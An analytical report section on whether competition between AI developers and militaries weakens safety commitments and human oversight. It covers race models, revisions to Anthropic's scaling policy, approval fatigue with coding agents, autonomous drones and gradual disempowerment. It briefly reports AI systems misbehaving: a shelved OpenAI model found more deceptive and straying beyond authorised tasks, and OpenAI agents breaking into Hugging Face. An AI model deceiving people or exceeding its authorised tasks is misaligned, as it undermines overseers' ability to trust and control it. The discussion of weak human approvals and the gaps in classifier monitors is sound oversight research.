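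The response to a safety improvement can outweigh the improvement itself. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, use a cautious version, or use the most powerful version it can build. In one example with fairly low enmity, a state that is behind stops using the technology once the most powerful version has more than about a 17 per cent chance of causing disaster each time it is used. Above about 20 per cent, the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both use only the cautious version.

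Suppose researchers then reduce the danger of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 per cent. Both states now use it, and the overall risk of disaster in that example rises from about 4 to about 17 per cent, even if the states settle on the safest equilibrium. Further improvements would lower the risk again, because the states are already using the technology as aggressively as they can. Safety improvements backfire in this way only when rivals had been holding back out of fear. Where developers already race at full speed, better methods of control still reduce the danger, though perhaps by less than their inventors hope.

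### Would buyers reward control?

The race models assume that safety slows a developer down, and they leave out customers who might pay for it. Gan explicitly excludes revenue from customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that companies in most industries invest in safety because customers, courts and regulators make carelessness expensive. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but these pressures keep them from cutting safety to get there first. Being first may also not be a great advantage in AI, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

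The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and expect controlling AI to be a growing part of people's jobs. They argue that businesses have little use for a poorly controlled system because it makes too many errors, and that regulation can strengthen the incentive to keep people in charge. They compare AI accidents to nuclear power accidents. States raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no equivalent race in nuclear power, because people near the plants felt the effects of accidents and public opposition was strong. They exclude military AI from the comparison.

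Some developers, including the AI company Anthropic, hope for a "race to the top", in which competition spreads safeguards instead of eroding them. If one company shows that a safeguard is affordable and attracts customers or talented staff with it, others have to match it.

A small change to the 2013 model, not made in the original paper, shows how strongly buyers would have to reward safety to lower the risk of disaster. Suppose that each unit of safety still reduces a team's speed by one unit, but that extra sales and investment restore a fraction *b* of that loss. When teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, they choose a safety level of μ/[*en*(1 − *b*)]. For five teams with μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the risk of disaster falls from 0.60 to 0.43 if *b* is 0.3, and to zero if *b* is 0.6. Buyers therefore do not have to offset all of the lost speed, but they do have to reward the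 precautions that prevent disasters, not only the precautions they can see.

Buyers also need a careful company to buy from. Askell and colleagues describe responsible development as a collective action problem when all companies would be better off if they were all careful, but each expects to gain by being careless. The following payoffs, chosen for illustration, have this form:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
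|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Company is careless | 4 | 1 |

Carelessness gains the company 1 whatever its rival does, so a fine of more than 1 makes care the better choice in both cases. Customers have less influence than such a fine. If they leave a careless company for a careful rival, the careless company's payoff might fall from 4 to 2. But if the rival is careless too, customers have nowhere better to go, and carelessness still gains the company 1. The company then does better to be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful too.

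Askell and colleagues list five factors that favour cooperation: trust, a larger gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a larger loss when everyone is careless. They add that a single-round game is too pessimistic, because companies usually interact many times and so can build trust and retaliate against cheats.

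### Talking about a race

Developers act on what they believe about their rivals, so talk of a race can have the same effect as a real one. In the 2013 model with two teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 and no known capabilities, both teams choose complete safety. If each wrongly believed that three more teams were competing, both would cut their safety to 0.4, and the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 60 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that fear of a German atomic bomb helped to drive the American bomb project. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

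In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treat the story of a race as a risk in itself, alongside the risks of an actual race, such as corner-cutting. The defence analyst Paul Scharre has argued that military competition in AI is not an arms race in the strict sense, but that believing it is one could lead states to skimp on testing and field unsafe systems.

Some people also have an interest in promoting the idea of a race. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on later research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, large technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the threat of Chinese dominance to argue against AI safety regulation. This is a good reason to check claims about how close a rival is, but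 it does not show that the rivalry is imaginary, because companies can exaggerate a race with China and still be racing one another.

### Harm that buyers cannot punish

Markets reward control best when the buyer suffers from a failure, notices it in time and can blame the right company. If a billing agent sends out wrong invoices, the payments company running it will hear from customers within weeks and can change supplier. Askell and colleagues identify several reasons these conditions may not hold for AI.

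Buyers may be unable to judge a system before they use it, because they cannot inspect a complex neural network themselves and even its developer may be overconfident about it. They can wait to see which products fail when the software only processes invoices, but not when nobody could reverse the failure.

The harm may also fall on people who are not customers, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. A court can make the developer pay, but only up to what the developer owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion can remove a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. On average, the safeguard saves society $10 billion but saves the company at most $100 million, which is 1 per cent of its worth, so a company that cares only about profit will not pay more than $100 million for it.

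Speed makes these problems worse. If one system gives its developer a large and sudden advantage, the developer may no longer need customers' approval or fear rivals' retaliation, and courts and regulators may act too late. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, which would give buyers and regulators time to learn from smaller failures. Their case is therefore strongest for products whose faults show up early and hurt customers, and weakest for a rare loss of control that harms everyone at once, because no buyer or court could punish the developer enough afterwards to make prevention worth its cost.

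## Have developers loosened their safeguards because of rivals?

Race models predict that a developer with a close rival will take fewer precautions than it would alone. The clearest direct evidence of this is from February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause and named its competitors as the reason.

### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. The policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

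The promise always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception considerably by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic could therefore have loosened its safeguards because of ordinary competition from that point, 16 months before it dropped the promise altogether.

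Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. One measure that became a recommendation is RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop even states from stealing a model's weights. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of a TIME report, the board and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, approved the new policy unanimously. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

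### Would pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic describes the difficulty as a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. On this argument, pausing alone could increase the danger to everyone, which the usual account of a race to the bottom does not claim.

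Whether a pause raises or lowers the overall risk depends on how far it sets a company back and how careless the rivals are. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build a powerful system first, and that only the first system matters. The careful company's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the careless company's has a 30 per cent chance, so the overall risk is 20 per cent. A pause could cut the careful company's figure to 2 per cent. If the pause also reduced its chance of finishing first from 50 to 20 per cent, the overall risk would rise to 24.4 per cent. If that chance fell only to 40 per cent, the overall risk would drop to 18.8 per cent.

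If the rival's system were no more dangerous than the careful company's, pausing would never raise the overall risk. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if its rivals are clearly less careful, and every developer is tempted to believe that about its rivals. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise because of what it expected rivals to do.

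### Other reasons for the change

Kaplan's statement is direct evidence of motive. But a company that wants to drop an expensive promise may prefer to blame competitors, and Anthropic had other reasons. Williams and Freund report that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

That incentive was becoming stronger. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it. If a model did, Anthropic would have to explain how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue harmful goals of its own. Version 3.0 replaced this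 threshold with a higher one and recommends, but does not require, a comparable argument. Anthropic still did some of this work, publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Even so, a company with no competitors might also have wanted to rewrite commitments that were about to become harder to meet.

Anthropic had already relaxed some rules without citing rivals. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying the shorter schedule favored frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its current security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that so few employees could steal a model that the change would not affect the risk much.

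Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without rivals, but some of the safeguards would still have been hard to build. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has claimed that RAND Security Level 5, an even higher standard, is not currently possible. A developer without rivals would face the same technical obstacle, but it could wait until someone overcame it. Competition therefore better explains why Anthropic refused to promise to wait than why a safeguard is missing.

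### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic did not remove any existing safeguard. It still promises to maintain its protections against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons, which include filters on inputs and outputs, controls on who may bypass the filters, and security for the weights. The change therefore weakened a promise about future models rather than making a current model harder to stop or correct. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low.

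The new policy also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies already create, the report must be approved by its board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees parts of the policy.

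Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was still the current version on 2 December, according to Anthropic. Its Appendix A sets out three situations in which Anthropic's obligations depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
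| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | It will match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and delay until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but will not necessarily delay |

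These commitments do not cover a close race against a careless rival. The first applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, the second only if no competitor is careless, and the third only if a rival has a better safeguard. The pattern resembles the 2013 race model by Armstrong and his colleagues, in which a leader can take full precautions if it is far ahead but cuts them if a rival is close. Since version 3.1, in April 2026, Anthropic has stated explicitly in the policy that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but this is not a commitment that outsiders can hold it to.

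Anthropic also has to judge what competitors are doing in secret. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies. If it lacks the evidence that the first two require, it has no duty to delay.

### A threshold met in November

Appendix A may soon have practical consequences. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if AI normally improved ninefold each year, it would now improve about 81-fold (nine times nine).

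On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. METR had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models had met the threshold by mid-July. METR calculated from the private version of the company's August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not yet met the threshold.

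Anthropic's duty to delay building a highly capable model depends on what it believes about its competitors, and outsiders cannot easily check its reasoning. The company withheld some forecasts from METR's published assessment, saying its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Such redactions may slow the race, but they also make oversight harder. Anthropic's policy partly compensates by requiring an external review whenever a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge its conclusions.

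### Honesty or retreat?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but viewed it more favorably after reading it closely. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would encourage it to play down the risk that its own models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its decisions. They prefer the third option because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

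Williams and Freund also think a pause would have been a valuable signal. If a leading developer stopped work because it could not make its system safe, the public and governments would notice, which might help solve the collective action problem. Acknowledging unacceptable danger in a Risk Report and then justifying going ahead would not have the same effect. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. They add that if Anthropic believes the problem is collective, it should push harder for regulation.

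Critics of the change object that Anthropic let people believe its promise was binding. Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct that impression, though they think the promise was always conditional. Even if it was, the default has changed, which matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Under the old policy, Anthropic planned strong future safeguards by default and needed a reason to lower them. It now plans weaker ones and will adopt some stronger safeguards only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

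### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added a similar exception to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model whose capabilities reach a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At a "Critical" threshold, the requirement also applies during development. But if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust these requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

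These conditions are stricter than matching a rival, but they set no fixed minimum. If a rival has almost no safeguards, a company's own can be more protective and still be weak. The test of overall risk has a similar gap. Suppose an unguarded model gives attackers a 10 per cent chance of success, and each additional weakly guarded model adds half a percentage point. Each company could fairly call its own contribution small, but ten companies would together add five points.

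Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, which suggests that the clause remained in force. Such a clause shows that a company expects competition to affect its standards, but it doesn't lower those standards unless the company uses it.

Google DeepMind included a more general condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. All three companies have thus written into their frameworks that their safeguards may depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's clause, like Anthropic's old one, is an exception to a standing requirement, whereas Anthropic now makes some stronger safeguards conditional from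 the outset.

### Shorter tests

A company can also loosen its safeguards by spending less time on tests, without changing its policy. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some models, down from months previously. According to the report, people familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient. The Decoder noted that the new framework, which combines automated tests with in-depth reviews, came out shortly after such reports.

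The company's answer is plausible but incomplete. Software can try thousands of known jailbreaks overnight, which might take people weeks. But automated tests mostly check for failures that people have already thought of, a criticism Wiener made of failsafe devices in 1964. A shorter test would be clear evidence of weaker control if it missed faults that a longer one would have caught. The reports show that testers had less time, but not how many faults they missed as a result.

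Independent safety grades don't isolate the effect of rivals either. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, gave its highest overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. No company scored above a D for its preparations against existential risks. The grades could be low because competition discourages spending on safety, or because nobody yet knows how to control such systems.

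### Cases of restraint

Developers have also held back models while competition was intense. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

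OpenAI decided not to release a model because it did not reliably respect the limits people had set. This decision bears more directly on controllability than a change to a policy document does. The delay was short, since the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when another failure would have been especially damaging. The case shows that a company competing with rivals can reject an unsafe model, but not that it would do so without public scrutiny or if the delay were much longer.

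In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before models with similar hacking abilities became widely available. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was much better than its predecessors at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Defenders had a head start of about two months before Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

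On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He wanted time to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no specific incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). News accounts differ on the scope of the decision. The Associated Press and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describe a delay in training, whereas *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

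Anthropic's shares, listed only 11 days earlier, rose on news of the pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's share price is weak evidence, because investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter. Still, it counts against the claim that a developer under commercial pressure cannot delay a release at all. Moving staff to alignment probably sets the company back more than the delay does, because it leaves fewer people to work on the next model's capabilities.

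### The statement against Anthropic

Twelve days before Amodei's announcement, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build such AI first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

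A long list of signatures shows that many people distrust a company, but it isn't evidence about how controllable the company's models are. The accusation of racing is harder to dismiss, because Amodei concedes part of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he defends Anthropic's record while calling for the industry to slow down. He accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, and that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. But he argues that being ahead also helps Anthropic drive a race to the top, and that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He still rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

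Amodei's main evidence that rivals follow Anthropic's example comes from hiring. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This is plausible, but Amodei is an interested party. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice partly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic.

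Mowshowitz also has a more basic objection. Amodei acknowledges that a company can set an example for its rivals without leading them, though less effectively. If so, Anthropic could slow down and keep some of its influence. The case for slowing down depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose and how much it speeds up its rivals by staying ahead, but Amodei doesn't estimate either.

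## Does competition take people out of the loop?

Developers decide what controls an AI system comes with, but operators and users decide whether to use them. A person is "in the loop" if the system waits for their approval before it acts, and "on the loop" if it acts by itself while they watch and can step in. Waiting for approval slows a system down more than being watched does, so a company that wants to keep pace with rivals has a reason to stop requiring approval.

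Suppose a programmer takes 50 minutes to write a software change and a colleague takes 10 minutes to check it. If they do one change at a time, skipping the check lets them produce 20 per cent more. Now suppose an agent writes the change in one minute. The check then takes ten of the eleven minutes, and skipping it makes the work eleven times as fast. Checking takes no longer than before, but a rival who skips it gains far more, so faster agents increase what Dafoe calls competitive pressure.

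The payments company's reviewer has six hours to approve 300 changes, which leaves 72 seconds for each. To spend ten minutes on each change, the company would need nine reviewers. If it will neither hire more nor slow the agent down, its reviews become a formality. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes a similar bottleneck in science, where researchers struggle to validate all the ideas that AI agents produce.

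### Do people read what they approve?

The best data come from coding agents, because their developers can count approvals. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval before each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented.

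Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to do coding work, and the firm replaced one request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

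The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than ordinary users, but knowing someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Low stakes do not explain why they did worse as sessions went on, since the stakes stayed the same. Fatigue or habit is a more likely cause, unless the people with long sessions were less careful to begin with.

Anthropic also ran the dangerous commands through an automated classifier, a program that blocks actions it rates as harmful. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89.0 per cent, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Having a person approve every command as well would have raised the share caught to 89.6 per cent.

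Anthropic tested its own product, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation of the security claims. He agreed that constant approval requests do not keep people safe, but he doubted that any classifier could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package that looked like a normal part of running tests.

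In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission checks turned off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point turned them off or told the agent not to ask again about commands. The classifier gives these users a check they lacked, but for the rest it moves routine oversight from a person to software made by the agent's own developer. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

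### Watching instead of approving

People can stop approving each step and still supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from before the new default. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

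Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. The interruptions show that people were paying attention, but not that they would have caught a dangerous action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Preventing harm was not among the five most common reasons. The comparison also partly reflects differences between kinds of people, because anyone who completed 750 sessions within a few months of signing up was an unusually heavy user.

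Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that users' habits changed as well as the models' abilities.

People also oversaw less of the harder work. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic used Claude to estimate these figures, and manual checks showed that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks have more steps to approve, but also more chances for an agent to make a mistake that nobody notices.

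### Was rivalry the cause?

Neither of Anthropic's studies measured competition. Anthropic attributes the growth in autonomy to users' increasing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements. People can also tire of approving an AI's actions when they have no competitors.

There is more evidence of rivalry in how companies adopt these tools. Anthropic reports that business users of the automatic mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes, although the teams that adopted it may have been faster already. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes human review of every command as a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, also has an automated review mode.

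Managers also push their staff to use AI. Meta aimed for agents to assist with 55 per cent of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. The Deep Dive's *75% Of Google's New Code Now AI-Generated* cites a Bloomberg report that Google was trying to unify its coding projects amid concern that rivals, especially Anthropic, were gaining ground. But companies can push staff to write code with AI without pushing them to stop checking it. At Google, AI's share of new code rose from 25 per cent in October 2024 to 75 per cent in 2026, and human developers still review this code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

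Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but not significantly accelerating the whole process. This is evidence against the idea that close competition quickly takes people out of the loop, since few companies face stronger competition. However, if the changes needed a human because the AI could not complete them alone, people stayed because they were useful, not because the company wanted oversight, and the figure will fall as models improve. The figure also counts people who helped to produce the code, so it is weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked the result.

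### Jamming and autonomous weapons

In war, the enemy tries to outpace an army's weapons and to cut them off from the people who control them. Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio signals that carry a drone pilot's commands and video. A drone that its pilot must steer until impact often misses when the signal fails on the final approach. Engineers have responded with software that lets the pilot select a target on the screen and then steers the drone to it without a signal.

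Kateryna Bondar reported in a March 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An army needs almost seven drones for each hit at a success rate of 15 per cent, but fewer than one and a half at 75 per cent. An army that insists on human control until impact therefore pays several times as much for each hit.

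The loss of control is limited because the pilot still chooses the target, but the pilot can no longer call off the attack in the last seconds, when a closer view might show that the truck is an ambulance. Jamming does not always lead to autonomy. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, so the pilot can keep control until impact. But the cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag.

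Letting software choose the targets is a much larger step. Bondar described full autonomy as still an aspiration in Ukraine in early 2025. Jamming is one incentive to develop it. Another is that an army short of pilots could have one person supervise dozens of drones.

US policy does not require a person to approve each attack. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The original 2012 version addressed jamming by requiring that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle not pick new targets by itself if it lost contact with its operator. An enemy who gains an advantage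 by dropping such a rule gives other armies a reason to drop it too, and can create the urgent need that justifies waiving the review.

In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. Danzig's *Technology Roulette* (2018) had already criticised this way of thinking, arguing that technological superiority is not the same as security. Militaries adopt complex systems before they understand them, and rivals copy those systems, so each country is exposed to the others' accidents as well as its own. Danzig found little reassurance in keeping a person in the loop, because that person may have only moments to decide and depends on information that other machines have selected.

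Hegseth's department soon came into conflict with Anthropic, whose models it was using on classified networks. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February, two days after Anthropic's weaker safety policy took effect, Amodei refused to drop these exclusions. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but said that current AI was not reliable enough for them. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

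The dispute shows that a developer under commercial pressure can refuse to loosen a limit, even when refusing is expensive, but that one refusal achieves little if the customer can buy from another developer. OpenAI said that its agreement also restricted the use of its models in autonomous weapons, but only where law or policy requires human control. Since US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, this limit is weaker than Anthropic's.

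### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Stock markets stopped relying on human approval of individual trades long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest share traders in the United States, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, described what went wrong in an October 2013 order.

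Knight was installing new software so that its customers could use a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that day. A technician failed to copy the software to one of eight servers. On that server, a signal reused by the new software still activated a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function was supposed to split an order into smaller ones and stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. But Knight had since moved the code that counted the shares, so the function kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

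Knight's staff could have disconnected the system at any time, but they did not know what was wrong. The firm's computers had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working. The old function then started on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

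Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Its main tool for monitoring risk relied on people watching a screen. Haste may have contributed, since the SEC had approved the exchange's programme only a month earlier, but the SEC blamed missing controls, not competition, in its order.

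The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have controls to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the rule. European Union rules go further and require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. US exchanges also stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, and again at 13 per cent, except late in the day. A 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day.

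These rules require machines to stop at set limits, which gives people time to work out what is happening, but they do not put a person back into each trade. Because the rules apply to every firm, a careful firm does not lose business to one that saves money by leaving out the limits. Regulators could require something similar of AI agents, but they would need to know what to limit. That is clearer for a broker, which can measure its exposure in dollars, than for a coding agent, which can do serious damage with one short command.

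### Gradual disempowerment

Knight lost control of one system for less than an hour. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others, argues that humanity could lose control permanently through many small acts of delegation. The loss would be passive, with no AI system resisting anyone.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because institutions need people to do things for them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats its population risks strikes, lower tax revenue and an army that refuses its orders. If AI systems do most of this work, institutions can function without people's cooperation and have less reason to look after them.

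Losses in one area can then spread to others. Companies that earn most of their income from AI can spend it on lobbying for looser rules. A government that gets its revenue from those companies has more reason to listen to them than to its citizens. Competition puts any one company or state that holds back at a disadvantage. Critch's story of the automated factories depends on governments failing to step in, and Kulveit and his co-authors offer a reason they might fail.

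One objection is that people can keep power and income without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. Oil states offer an imperfect test, because their governments depend less on taxing their citizens' work. Many are autocracies, but Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, has remained democratic. This suggests that already strong institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them. However, even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and his co-authors describe a world in which states would not need them.

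### Where institutions keep people in charge

Societies already keep people in charge of machines where mistakes could do serious harm, even when companies could save money by removing them. Autopilots fly airliners for most of a typical flight, but US rules still require at least two pilots. Aircraft makers and airlines have been interested in letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency studied the idea and concluded in 2025 that there was not enough evidence that it would be as safe as current practice with today's cockpits. An airline that pays for a second pilot doesn't lose business to its rivals if they must do the same.

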